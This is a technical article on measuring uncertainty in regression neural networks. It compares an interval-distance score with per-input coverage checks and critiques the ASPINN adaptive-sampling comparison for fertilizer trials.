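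Incomplete training has a similar effect. Pearce and colleagues found that their quality-driven loss was more sensitive to the training settings than the Gaussian loss and needed two to ten times as many passes through the data. If a researcher trains a network with each loss for the same number of passes, the quality-driven network's intervals may be further from ideal only because its training has not finished.

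### Error and stated uncertainty

In all these cases, "ignorance" can mean either error or stated uncertainty. Error is how wrong the interval is, which only someone who knows f(x) and σ(x) can calculate. Stated uncertainty is the model's own measure of how wrong its estimate may be, such as the epistemic standard deviation of an ensemble. The distance measures only error, and it treats stated uncertainty as another source of error.

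Suppose the noise standard deviation is 1 and two models both estimate it correctly. One has a centre error of 0.1 and an estimated epistemic standard deviation of 1, which gives a half-width of 2.77. The other has a centre error of 0.8 and an estimated epistemic standard deviation of 0. Both have a distance of about 1.6. The distance therefore doesn't distinguish a nearly correct prediction with high epistemic uncertainty from a badly wrong one with none, a difference that would matter to a farmer choosing a fertilizer rate.

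*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025), which concerns estimating a camera's position and orientation from an image, tests directly whether stated uncertainty rises with prediction error. Its score runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 if the uncertainty always increases with the error. Even a model whose stated uncertainty equaled its s at every input would not reach 1, because each error is a random draw. If s is 2 at one input and 0.5 at another, and the errors are independent and Gaussian, the input with the smaller s will still have the larger error 16% of the time. The score also ignores scale, so multiplying every stated uncertainty by ten would leave it unchanged.

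*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) compared calibration measures for regression and found them inconsistent with one another. It identifies the lack of a true value for uncertainty as a major obstacle, because nobody can check which measure is right. A test problem with known noise removes only part of this obstacle. The amount of ignorance a model should report depends on how far its estimate tends to be from f(x), and one trained model gives only one error at each input.

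### Comparing datasets with one method

Much of this criticism does not apply to a narrower use of the distance, which is to compare datasets. If a researcher trains the same kind of interval model on each dataset, the way the model allows for ignorance and the interval its loss is designed to produce stay the same. In the first table, the average distance rises with s whether or not the intervals include ignorance, so a dataset that leaves the model with less error will tend to produce a smaller distance. Morales and Sheppard use the distance this way when they train a separate network of the same type on the data from each sampling method.

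The ranking is still imperfect if the loss has a limiting gap of its own, because the distance depends only on the larger of the centre and width errors. In the two-input example, the width error in the limit is 0.34 at the quieter input and 0.60 at the noisier one, so centre errors smaller than these don't affect the distance. Two datasets with centre errors of 0.1 and 0.3 would receive the same score at both inputs. The distance is therefore least informative late in data collection, when the centre errors are small.

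More data can even increase the distance. A network trained on little data may happen to give the noisier input the ideal half-width, 5.88. As data accumulate, minimising the loss reduces the half-width to 5.28, and the distance at that input rises to 1.2 if the interval is centred correctly.

### Repairs

Averaging the distance over many simulated training sets reduces the effect of chance. At one input, with s = 0.5 and a noise-only interval, the distance has a standard deviation of 0.60 between training sets. The standard error of its average is 0.19 with ten sets and 0.06 with a hundred. To separate s = 0.5 from s = 0.4 by two standard errors, a researcher would need about 94 training sets for each value of s.

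The repeats are more useful if the researcher records the signed centre error as well as the distance. The mean of this error over training sets is the bias, and its standard deviation shows how much the estimate varies. If these are 0.3 and 0.4 at some input, the typical error is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and a model whose epistemic standard deviation is 0.2 there is far too confident. This is close to the reference distribution that Jiménez and colleagues recommend, which they estimated with the 20 simulated datasets described earlier. They argue that only such a simulation can separate the effects of data and training. Success at a practical task such as detecting unusual inputs is weaker evidence, because it also depends on how those inputs differ from the training data. For real data, they suggest splitting the dataset into separate parts and training a model on each, although each model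 then learns from fewer examples.

The researcher should also measure the limiting gap of the training loss. In a test problem, they can calculate it, as in the two-input example, or find it by training on a very large simulated dataset. A model's remaining error is the distance between its bounds and the bounds that the loss would give with unlimited data. Subtracting the gap from the model's distance to the ideal bounds does not give this error, because the errors do not add. At the quieter input, for example, the gap is 0.68. A model with the loss's limiting half-width and a centre error of 0.3 also has a distance of 0.68, so subtraction leaves zero. Comparing its bounds with the loss's limiting bounds gives 0.6, the correct total for that centre error.

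Researchers should report coverage with the distance because it shows whether a small distance comes from leaving out model ignorance. For s = 2, the interval with the smaller average distance, 3.19, contains only 62% of outcomes. Overall coverage would hide the trade-off between quiet and noisy inputs, since 98% and 92% average to 95%, so coverage has to be measured at each input.

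## Checking coverage at each input

A researcher who knows f(x) and σ(x) can measure coverage at a single input by training the same method on many simulated datasets and examining all the intervals it gives there. Sluijterman and colleagues proposed this check in their 2021 paper on evaluating uncertainty estimates. It has four steps:

1. Fix a set of test inputs.
2. Simulate a training set from the known problem, train the method on it, and compute its prediction interval and confidence interval at every test input.
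3. Repeat step 2 with fresh outcomes, 100 times in their recipe.
4. At each test input, average the probability that the prediction interval contains a new outcome, and count how often the confidence interval contains f(x).

If the noise is Gaussian, the probability in step 4 has a formula. For an interval from l̂(x) to û(x), it is

Φ((û(x) − f(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((l̂(x) − f(x))/σ(x))

where Φ is the probability below a given value under the standard Gaussian distribution. The three-member ensemble's interval ran from 0.095 to 4.105. With a true mean of 2.3 and a noise standard deviation of 1, its coverage is Φ(1.805) − Φ(−2.205) = 0.951. Drawing test outcomes and counting them would give the same answer on average, but with more random error.

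To reduce the results to one number, Sluijterman and colleagues use

score = average over x of (coverage at x − target)²

They call this a Brier score, a name that usually refers to the squared error of a probability forecast. Lower scores are better. The score equals the squared error of the average coverage plus the variance of coverage between inputs, so a method must have accurate coverage at each input to score well. The square root gives the typical error, so a score of 0.01 means coverage is typically off by 10 percentage points.

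With an 80% target, intervals wide enough to contain everything score 0.2² = 0.04, and intervals that contain nothing score 0.64. Any score above 0.04 means coverage is below 60% at some inputs. Even perfect 80% confidence intervals would score about 0.0016 by chance, because the observed coverage at an input has a standard error of 4 points over 100 training sets.

### Why one test set is not enough

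The usual check is to train one model and compute the fraction of held-out outcomes that fall inside its intervals. This estimates average coverage, which *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) uses to define a valid interval. Sluijterman and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this check.

Prediction intervals reflect both noise and model ignorance, so their coverage cannot show whether a model separates the two correctly, even when measured at each input. The check therefore also tests confidence intervals. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the epistemic variance should be 0.25. A model that estimates a noise variance of 1.25 and an epistemic variance of 0 has the correct total, so its prediction intervals have the correct width. But its confidence intervals have zero width and almost never contain the true mean.

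Errors at different inputs are also linked, because they come from the same fitted model. For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin, f(x) = ax, using a method whose 95% confidence interval for the slope a is perfectly calibrated. The resulting intervals for f(x) contain the true mean at every input if the slope interval contains the true slope, and otherwise miss it everywhere except at x = 0. The measured coverage on one dataset is therefore either 100% or practically 0%, however large the test set is.

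Prediction intervals are less sensitive to this problem, but it still affects them. In a 2023 revision of the paper, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a straight line to 25 points and used classical theory to compute exact 80% prediction intervals. They repeated this 500 times, with 500 test outcomes each time. Measured coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. Random variation in the test outcomes contributes a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points, so most of that range comes from the small training sets.

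Finally, errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The revision gives the example of a weather forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome 85% of the time in winter and 95% in summer. If the two seasons are equally long, average coverage is exactly 90%, but the per-input score is 0.0025. A researcher can also tune average coverage directly. In the 2021 experiments, Sluijterman and colleagues chose dropout's rate and noise level to bring coverage on held-out training data close to 68%.

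### The 2021 experiments

One study compared Monte Carlo dropout, using 100 passes, with a bootstrap of 50 networks, each trained on a resampled version of the data. The true mean was f(x) = (2x − 1)³ for x between −0.5 and 0.5, and each training set had 1,000 points. With a constant noise standard deviation of 0.2, both methods' prediction intervals had average coverage of outcomes close to the target in all 100 simulations. But at some inputs their 80% confidence intervals contained the true mean in every simulation, and at others they almost never did. This problem didn't show up in the prediction intervals' coverage because most of their width came from the noise.

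The second experiment changed the noise standard deviation to 0.1 + x², although both methods still assumed constant noise. With a target of 90%, average coverage was 86% for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout. The bootstrap therefore did better on the usual check, but dropout had the better per-input score, at 0.005 compared with 0.011.

The scores also show how much coverage varied between inputs. The bootstrap's average coverage was off by 0.04, which contributes 0.0016 to its score. The remaining 0.0094 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between inputs. Dropout's average coverage was off by 0.07, which accounts for nearly all of its score, and the standard deviation between inputs was at most about 4 points. Such even coverage is surprising for a method that assumes constant noise. Perhaps the spread of dropout's passes, or the errors in its mean, happened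 to offset the changes in noise. If so, the good score does not show that dropout estimated either part of the uncertainty correctly.

A third experiment used 250 training points, few of them near x = 0. On one dataset, dropout's 80% prediction intervals covered an average of 0.831 of outcomes, and the bootstrap's covered 0.868. Dropout was closer to the target, but its confidence intervals narrowed where data were scarce and widened where data were plentiful. The bootstrap's confidence intervals did the opposite, as they should. Over 100 simulations, dropout's confidence intervals also had poor coverage between −0.2 and 0.1, where there were few training inputs.

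The last experiment used two random forests to simulate outcomes from the Boston Housing data. Each method trained on 366 houses and was tested on 100.

| Method, 80% target | Score, prediction intervals | Average width | Score, confidence intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.034 | 0.796 | 0.147 | 0.378 |
| Dropout | 0.029 | 0.979 | 0.042 | 0.884 |

Dropout's confidence intervals scored much better than the bootstrap's, but their score of 0.042 is slightly worse than the 0.04 that infinitely wide intervals would get. They were more than twice as wide as the bootstrap's and nearly as wide as dropout's own prediction intervals. The ratio of dropout's confidence interval width to its prediction interval width implies that it attributed roughly four-fifths of its total variance to ignorance. The bootstrap's confidence intervals were too narrow, and at many houses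 they rarely contained the true mean. The experiment therefore shows only that this score penalizes overly wide intervals less than overly narrow ones, not that dropout measured ignorance well.

Dropout's lead disappeared in the 2023 revision, where the confidence-interval scores were 0.147 for the bootstrap and 0.15 for dropout. The cause is unclear because Sluijterman and colleagues had switched to concrete dropout, trained the networks for longer and replaced the forests with deeper ones. In the experiment with varying noise, concrete dropout scored 0.0011 and the bootstrap 0.011, as expected of a dropout method that no longer assumes constant noise.

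In the revision, with 1,000 training points, dropout again had better average coverage (0.83 compared with 0.75) and a higher log-likelihood, but its confidence intervals still narrowed in the sparse region. The revision also reports that both methods had substantial bias there.

### Bias and the coverage of true means

Sluijterman and colleagues used the same check in their 2022 paper on bootstrapped deep ensembles, which add an estimate of the variation due to random outcomes. They simulated outcomes from eight standard datasets, with 100 training sets for each, and used ensembles of five networks. The table gives scores for five of the datasets, with a target of 80%.

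| Simulated dataset | Confidence intervals: deep ensemble | Confidence intervals: bootstrapped deep ensemble | Confidence intervals: concrete dropout | Prediction intervals: deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| Concrete strength | 0.082 | 0.026 | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| Robot arm | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.510 | 0.003 |
| Power plant | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.360 | 0.0007 |
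| Wine quality | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.260 | 0.015 |

On the power-plant data, the coverage of the deep ensemble's prediction intervals was typically within 3 percentage points of the target at each input, while the coverage of its confidence intervals was typically off by 35 points. Checking how often outcomes fell inside the prediction intervals, even at each input, would not have revealed this large error in the estimate of model ignorance.

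The bootstrapped version improved the confidence intervals on seven of the eight datasets. Ordinary deep ensembles scored worse than 0.04 on five of the eight, so at some inputs in each, fewer than 60% of their intervals contained the true mean. Sluijterman and colleagues traced the low coverage mainly to bias. For some simulated houses, the networks' predictions were wrong in the same direction in nearly every simulation. Non-Gaussian noise had a noticeable but much smaller effect. Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using the width of confidence intervals to detect unusual inputs, because the assumptions behind the intervals fail where training data are scarce.

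*Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that allowing for bias can improve coverage but make intervals much wider. With 20,000 training points and a target of 99%, a simple bootstrap's confidence intervals contained the true mean 16% of the time, and two other bootstrap methods reached 69%. The paper's own method, which accounts for bias, reached 95%, but its intervals spanned 27% of the full range of the true function, compared with 0.2% for the simple bootstrap. Increasing the training set to 50,000 points did not help the simple bootstrap, whose coverage fell slightly to 14%.

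Shared error is also easy to see in models of deterministic simulators, where little or no noise widens the intervals. In Chavare's crash simulations, the ten-network ensemble's coverage ranged from 5% to 67% across the five test runs. Nine networks had nearly identical errors of about 2.5%, while the tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.7%. In three runs, the tenth network disagreed with the others enough to widen the intervals and raise coverage to at least 65%. Replacing it with a better network would probably have lowered the ensemble's coverage.

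*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports similar shortfalls for networks that approximate solutions to physical equations. The target coverage was 90%. Raising the dropout rate from 0.01 to 0.20 increased coverage from 18% to 43% but reduced accuracy. Ensemble coverage rose from 52% with two networks to 72% with seven. These are averages over test data, so coverage could have been lower for some inputs.

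### Calibrated intervals in the 2025 simulations

Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, tested a method meant to correct such undercoverage. It places 200 evenly spaced thresholds across the range of the training outcomes and trains a separate network for each one to estimate the probability that an outcome falls below it. In the version they recommend, the lower bound is the highest threshold with an estimated probability of at most 2.5%, and the upper bound is the lowest threshold with an estimated probability of at least 97.5%. Rounding outwards to the nearest threshold widens the interval to allow for errors in the networks. They compare this interval with a naive one, the estimated mean plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations, which makes no allowance for the model's ignorance.

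The experiments used 500 simulated training sets from each of six known models. Coverage was measured at 2,000 test inputs, with 5,000 simulated outcomes per input. In the first model, y = x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the ideal interval is 3.92 wide at every input.

| Training points | Units per layer | Naive: coverage | Naive: width | Calibrated: coverage | Calibrated: width |
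|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 91.6% | 4.27 | 95.1% | 4.66 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 88.7% | 4.15 | 96.8% | 5.95 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 91.8% | 4.16 | 95.2% | 4.28 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 90.8% | 3.99 | 95.3% | 4.83 |

The naive intervals covered too few outcomes even though they were wider than the ideal ones on average. Either their centres were wrong, or they were too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others. The calibrated intervals reached the target coverage by being even wider.

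Average widths also give a lower limit for the interval distance PI_δ, which is never less than the gap between the model's average width and the ideal one. With 2,000 points and 50 units per layer, the calibrated intervals had a PI_δ of at least 5.95 − 3.92 = 2.03, more than half the ideal width, although their coverage was within 2 percentage points of the target.

The contrast is greater in the fourth model, where the noise varies and the ideal width averages about 5.9. With the same settings, the calibrated intervals had a width of 11.5 and 97.0% coverage. The naive intervals had a width of 10.1 but only 92.1% coverage.

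Wu and Politis computed coverage at each input but reported only the average, so their results do not show whether the calibrated intervals had the correct coverage at individual inputs. They also excluded inputs where the naive method estimated a negative variance, and these may have been some of the hardest.

### Current practice

Other recent studies differ in how much they average coverage. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) measures coverage at 100 inputs over 50 simulated datasets and then averages it, which lets errors cancel. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) plots the estimate's bias and the coverage of three bootstrap confidence intervals at every point of a grid, so a reader can see whether low coverage occurs where the estimate is biased.

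*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) averages the absolute error in coverage, so that overcoverage at some inputs can't cancel undercoverage at others. It studies networks that learn from many synthetic datasets and then make predictions for a new dataset without further training. In one example, a sine curve with exponential noise, a network's nominal 95% regions contained fewer than 95% of outcomes. Using its 96.8% regions instead would bring average coverage to 95%. But this correction raises the nominal level by the same amount at every input, so coverage remains above 95% at some inputs and below it at others.

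The design of a comparison can also put one method at a disadvantage. *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (2025) tests 99% confidence intervals in a region with no training data, and computes its bootstrap intervals from the quantiles of only ten networks' predictions. Even the full range of ten predictions would contain an eleventh prediction only 9/11 (82%) of the time, so low coverage for such a bootstrap could come from the small number of networks.

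On real data, researchers cannot draw new outcomes at will. If the dataset is very large, they can split it into one test set and 100 training sets, as the 2023 revision suggests. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) trains a second model on held-out data to estimate coverage at each input, and reports shortfalls and excesses separately. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides a software package with several such measures. These methods can test only prediction intervals, because the true mean is unknown.

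### Coverage compared with distance

Unlike the interval distance, coverage tests whether a model allows for the right amount of ignorance. In the earlier example with an epistemic standard deviation of 2, the interval that left it out had the smaller distance, but its coverage error is 0.11 against a 95% target, while the interval that included it has an error of zero. Coverage of the true mean also tests the epistemic estimate separately from the noise estimate.

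But coverage does not measure the amount of model ignorance. A model with an epistemic standard deviation of 10 also scores zero if its intervals are wide enough, even though its average distance from the ideal interval is 36. Once an interval contains nearly all outcomes, widening it further barely changes coverage but keeps increasing the distance.

Correct coverage also doesn't mean that the bounds are in the right place. If the true mean is 0 and the noise standard deviation is 1, an interval from −1.645 to 10 contains 95% of outcomes, but its distance from the ideal interval is 8.4. Skewed noise makes such errors likely, as in the earlier example of exponential noise. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) therefore suggests measuring separately how often outcomes fall below and above the interval. This would reveal that the interval from −1.645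 to 10 is misplaced, because 5% of outcomes fall below it and practically none above.

### Computing cost

A researcher can compute the distance for a single trained model, but measuring coverage at each input requires retraining the method on every simulated dataset. The 2021 experiments required 100 networks for dropout and 5,000 for the bootstrap on each problem. Wu and Politis needed about 100,000 small networks for each combination of model, sample size and network width, and they tested 60 combinations. Methods that need no training on new data, such as those Park and colleagues study, would make the check take much less computation.

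Estimating coverage precisely takes many training sets. If the true coverage is 95%, 100 training sets estimate the coverage of the true mean at one input with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 475. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that the many training sets are needed only when testing a method, not when using it. A researcher who already averages the distance over many training sets can compute coverage from the same intervals with almost no extra computation.

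## A published comparison that used the distance

Farm trials are slow because each plot receives one fertilizer rate and gives one yield per season. Adaptive sampling uses the data collected so far to choose which inputs to measure next. In a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Morales and Sheppard used the interval distance to compare four ways of choosing inputs. Three relied on existing estimates of model ignorance, from Monte Carlo dropout, a Gaussian process and an ensemble of normalizing flows. The fourth was their own method, adaptive sampling with prediction-interval neural networks (ASPINN), which had the smallest average distance on all four test problems.

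ASPINN repeats the same steps in every round:

1. Train a network to output interval bounds from the data collected so far.
2. Compute an index, Q, at every candidate input from the gaps between the bounds and nearby outcomes.
3. Use a Gaussian process to predict how much a measurement at each candidate would lower Q, and measure where the predicted drop is largest.

### The DualAQD loss

ASPINN trains one network to predict the mean and a second to output the bounds. The second network learns from a loss that Morales and Sheppard had introduced in 2022 under the name DualAQD (dual accuracy-quality-driven). For a batch of outcomes it is

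P + λ(e^(ξ − d_u) + e^(ξ − d_l))

where P is the average of |û(x) − y| + |y − l̂(x)|, d_u is the average of û(x) − y, d_l is the average of y − l̂(x), and ξ is the largest absolute error of the mean network in the batch.

P rewards narrow intervals. If an interval runs from 0 to 4, an outcome of 1 contributes 3 + 1 = 4, which is the width. An outcome of 5 contributes 1 + 5 = 6, which is the width plus twice the outcome's distance from the interval. On its own, P would pull both bounds to the median. The exponential terms push the bounds apart until their average distance from the outcomes is comparable to the largest error in the batch.

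The weight λ starts at 1 and changes after each pass through the data by η(0.95 − C), where C is the coverage on the whole training set. With η = 0.1, the value in the ASPINN experiments, a coverage of 90% raises λ by 0.005. At the end, the researcher keeps the network weights that gave the narrowest intervals with at least 95% coverage on held-out data.

Both of these steps average coverage over the sampled inputs, as the quality-driven loss of Pearce and colleagues does. That loss reduces coverage at noisy inputs to make the intervals narrower, so its target depends on how many sampled inputs are noisy. If DualAQD behaved the same way, each sampling method would train its network towards a different target.

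The derivative of the loss suggests that the problem is smaller here. Let F be the probability that an outcome at x falls below the upper bound. If the batch quantities are treated as fixed, the best upper bound satisfies

2F − 1 = λe^(ξ − d_u)

and the right-hand side is the same for every input in the batch. If it equals 0.95, then F is 0.975 at each of them, which is the ideal upper bound. The lower bound works the same way. So within a batch the loss aims at equal coverage for all inputs, and averaging the coverage only sets the common level.

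In practice, this target constrains the network only weakly. If the right-hand side rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the bound moves from 1.96 to 2.58 noise standard deviations, and above 1 no finite bound satisfies the equation. Morales and Sheppard also sort the training data by interval width, so that each batch contains intervals of similar width. The exponential terms then differ between quiet and noisy batches while λ stays the same, so the coverage levels also differ, by an amount that depends on the units of the outcomes. Each method's data can therefore still shift the target somewhat. Even so, sorting cut the average distance on a problem much like cos from 3.08 to 1.52 in the 2022 experiments.

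That paper also averages the bounds over repeated dropout passes, to account for model uncertainty. Averaging steadies the bounds but doesn't widen them, whereas Pearce and colleagues add a margin for the spread between networks. For ASPINN, Morales and Sheppard instead set the initial bias weights, the constants that a network adds to its units' inputs, so that the intervals start wide. Training should narrow them where there are data and leave them wide elsewhere, but the 2022 paper says that interval networks offer no guarantee outside the training data. In that paper's test on a real wheat field, the intervals widened where farmers had applied a nitrogen rate absent from the training years, but coverage over the whole field still fell below 95%.

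### The index Q

A wide interval could reflect noise or ignorance, and Morales and Sheppard argue that the width alone can't tell the two apart. They look at nearby outcomes instead. For a candidate input, Q uses all observations within a distance θ whose outcomes lie inside their own intervals:

Q = smallest gap between an upper bound and its outcome + smallest gap between an outcome and its lower bound

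If no observations lie within θ, Q is the full width of the interval at the candidate. The definition does not cover the case where neighbours exist but all of their outcomes lie outside their intervals.

Suppose that the interval runs from 0 to 4 at every input near the candidate.

| Outcomes nearby | Smallest gap above | Smallest gap below | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
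| 1, 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3, 1, 2, 3, 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 1, 2, 3, 3.8, 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the bounds are flat, Q is the width minus the range of the covered outcomes. A region with many outcomes close to both bounds gets a low Q, because the network could not narrow its intervals there without losing coverage. The outcome of 5 in the last row does not affect Q.

Morales and Sheppard describe Q as reflecting potential levels of epistemic uncertainty. The word "potential" matters because Q can be above zero even when the model has no ignorance left. If the model's intervals are exactly ideal and the noise is Gaussian, the expected Q is 3.92σ with one covered neighbour, 2.92σ with two, 1.29σ with ten and 0.45σ with fifty, so it is proportional to the noise. A typical input had about ten neighbours at the start of the cos problem.

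An interval that is too narrow causes the opposite error. If the true mean is 0, σ is 1 and the model's interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5, about 38 of 100 neighbouring outcomes fall inside it and span nearly its whole width. Q is then about 0.05, although the distance from the ideal interval is 2.92. Training for 95% coverage makes such narrow intervals unlikely over a large region, but they could occur in a small one.

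Q's dependence on noise may help when Q is used to guide sampling. Minimizing the average error of the estimated means requires a number of measurements at each input proportional to σ^(2/3), so an input with eight times the noise needs four times as many.

### Predicting the effect of a measurement

Retraining the networks for every possible measurement would take too long, so ASPINN uses a Gaussian process as a stand-in. It sets the variance at each candidate x to Q(x), and the covariance between two candidates to ρ√(Q(x)Q(x′)), with

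ρ = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2r²))

Under the usual updating rule, applied without noise, a measurement at one input reduces Q there to zero and multiplies Q at every other input by 1 − ρ². The predicted benefit is therefore the sum of ρ²Q over all candidates.

Take three candidates 0.15 apart, with Q equal to 4, 2 and 0.5. Morales and Sheppard set r to 0.15, so ρ² is 0.37 between neighbours and 0.02 between the outer two. The predicted reductions are

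- 4 + 0.37 × 2 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 4.7 for the first candidate
- 2 + 0.37 × 4 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 3.7 for the second
- 0.5 + 0.37 × 2 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.3 for the third.

ASPINN selects the first, and the values of Q become 0, 1.26 and 0.49. The calculation doesn't use the measurement's outcome, so the method can plan several measurements before making any. Each choice also makes nearby points less likely to be chosen.

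Morales and Sheppard acknowledge that Q would fall to zero at the measured input only if Q consisted entirely of model ignorance. The error does not accumulate, because ASPINN retrains its networks and recomputes Q in the next round, and may return to the same input.

### The experiment

Three of the test problems were cos, hetero and cosqr, the one-dimensional problems described earlier. The fourth was the simulated wheat field, where yield depends on rainfall, the direction of the slope, a radar signal related to soil moisture, and the nitrogen rate. The farmer controls only the nitrogen rate, so the methods set only that variable, using the same six values used to compute the distance. A real field could not have been used for this comparison because different methods would set different rates for the same site in the same season.

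Every run lasted 50 rounds, and Morales and Sheppard repeated it ten times with different random seeds. In the field problem, each round was a growing season with new random rainfall and a single measurement. The other problems had five new measurements per round, according to Morales Luna's (2025) dissertation on the same experiment, *Decomposable Neuro Symbolic Regression with Uncertainty Awareness*. Cos and hetero started from 200 points, so by the end each method had chosen 250 of its 450 points. Cosqr started from roughly 1,100 points, but only 14 of them were in three stretches that cover nearly half of the range.

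After each round, Morales and Sheppard trained a new DualAQD network on each method's data and computed the distance between its intervals and the ideal ones. The table gives the area under the curve of this distance over the 50 rounds, with the standard deviation over the ten repeats. Lower values are better.

| Method | cos | hetero | cosqr | Wheat field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPINN | 97.3 ± 7.9 | 86.0 ± 9.1 | 17.1 ± 1.4 | 496.9 ± 71.7 |
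| Dropout | 112.6 ± 24.2 | 113.8 ± 13.4 | 30.4 ± 3.6 | 614.7 ± 112.5 |
| Gaussian process | 123.9 ± 26.2 | 110.2 ± 13.6 | 23.1 ± 5.6 | 593.5 ± 107.4 |
| Flow ensemble | 113.4 ± 19.5 | 106.4 ± 16.3 | 25.6 ± 2.7 | 730.8 ± 74.6 |

ASPINN's area was 14% below that of the best rival on cos, 19% on hetero, 26% on cosqr and 16% on the field. It also varied less between repeats on every problem. The best rival was dropout on cos, the flow ensemble on hetero, and the Gaussian process on cosqr and the field.

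As calculated earlier, ASPINN's average distance on cos (its area divided by 50) was about a quarter of the mean ideal width. The best rival's average was higher by only 4% of that width, so most of the distance was common to all the methods.

### What the table ranks

The same kind of network produced every interval behind these scores, so the table ranks the datasets that the methods collected and does not measure the quality of their own intervals. Dropout could have given poor intervals and still chosen useful inputs, or the reverse. Morales and Sheppard did compare the methods' own intervals in the 2022 paper, on 1,000 points from the problem similar to cos. They found an average distance of 1.52 for DualAQD, 4.88 for the quality-driven ensemble of Pearce and colleagues, and 5.04 for intervals based on dropout.

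Morales and Sheppard had a sound reason for retraining a common network, which was to measure every method the same way. If each method had supplied its own intervals, the distance would have reflected both the value of the data and the method's allowance for ignorance, which the distance penalizes even when it is correct. With one type of network, a difference in distance is much more likely to come from the data.

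However, the score is not neutral, because ASPINN chooses its inputs with the same type of network that is used to compute the score. ASPINN takes measurements where a DualAQD network's bounds lie far from the outcomes, and the score depends on the bounds of a DualAQD network trained on the resulting data. Suppose these networks tend to give intervals that are too wide near the ends of the range. ASPINN would take more measurements there and improve its score, while a Gaussian process without this weakness would not direct extra measurements there. The extra data would be less useful to someone who planned to fit a different model.

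A direct test would be to train several kinds of model on each of the final datasets, such as a deep ensemble, a Gaussian process and a DualAQD network. If ASPINN's data gave the smallest distance with all of them, its advantage would not depend on using a DualAQD network to measure it. The published comparison is already the relevant one for a farmer who plans to use a DualAQD network.

The choice of settings may have favoured ASPINN too. Morales and Sheppard searched 16 combinations of θ and r and used the best, 0.25 and 0.15, throughout. They gave dropout the same network design as ASPINN and the Gaussian process the same kernel, but describe no comparable search for the other methods. If the search used the test problems themselves, some of ASPINN's lead could come from tuning.

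They also report that dropout tended to oversample some regions and neglect others. This could partly come from how a method chooses the five measurements in a round. The five inputs with the largest spread are likely to be neighbours, whereas ASPINN discounts inputs near those it has already picked. For the wheat field, each round had only one measurement and ASPINN still had the smallest area, so its lead there cannot come from how it chooses several inputs for the same round.

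The comparison included no method that chose inputs at random or spaced them evenly, so the table cannot show how much any of the four methods gained from estimating uncertainty. The Gaussian process comes closest to such a baseline, because with fixed settings its variance depends only on where the data lie, and it tends to spread measurements out. ASPINN's lead over it suggests that using the measured outcomes helps, perhaps by placing more measurements in noisy regions.

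### Statistical strength

Morales and Sheppard compared ASPINN with each rival by a paired t-test over the ten repeats. All 12 comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level. Morales Luna lists the p-values for the one-dimensional problems:

| ASPINN against | cos | hetero | cosqr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.038 | 0.00057 | 0.000003 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0054 | 0.00086 | 0.0077 |
| Flow ensemble | 0.044 | 0.0064 | 0.000005 |

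With 12 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 46%. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042. Five comparisons fall below that threshold: two on hetero, two on cosqr and one on the wheat field. The wheat field result is almost certainly the comparison with the flow ensemble, where the gap is widest.

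Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Holm's method gives the same protection but relaxes the threshold after each test that passes, and at least eight of the 12 comparisons remain significant under it. The comparisons with dropout and the flow ensemble on cos are not significant under either correction. If the test was two-sided, the p-value of 0.038 implies that ASPINN's lead of 15 over dropout has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 30, so the advantage could be trivial or large.

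The tests are not independent because all three comparisons on a problem use the same ten ASPINN runs, so a lucky set of runs would improve ASPINN's result in all three. Still, ASPINN came first on four different problems, and on cosqr its lead was large compared with the variation between runs. The evidence that ASPINN's data suited DualAQD networks better is good for hetero and cosqr and weak for cos.

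### Doubts about the noise levels

The relative distance of a quarter on cos depends on reading the printed noise parameter, 2 + 2cos(1.2x), as a standard deviation. That reading is clearly right for the 2022 paper, because Morales and Sheppard multiply the parameter by a standard Gaussian variable. The predictions in that paper had a mean squared error of 5.27, close to the mean noise variance of about 5.5.

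The adaptive-sampling runs, by contrast, seem to have used the parameter as a variance. Morales Luna fitted formulas to the data that ASPINN had collected, and the last formula for cos was almost exactly the true mean. Its average squared error on those data was 2.06. The error should be around 1.9 if the parameter were a variance, and again around 5.5 if it were a standard deviation. If it was a variance, ASPINN's average distance on cos is 40% of the mean ideal width, as calculated earlier, instead of 26%.

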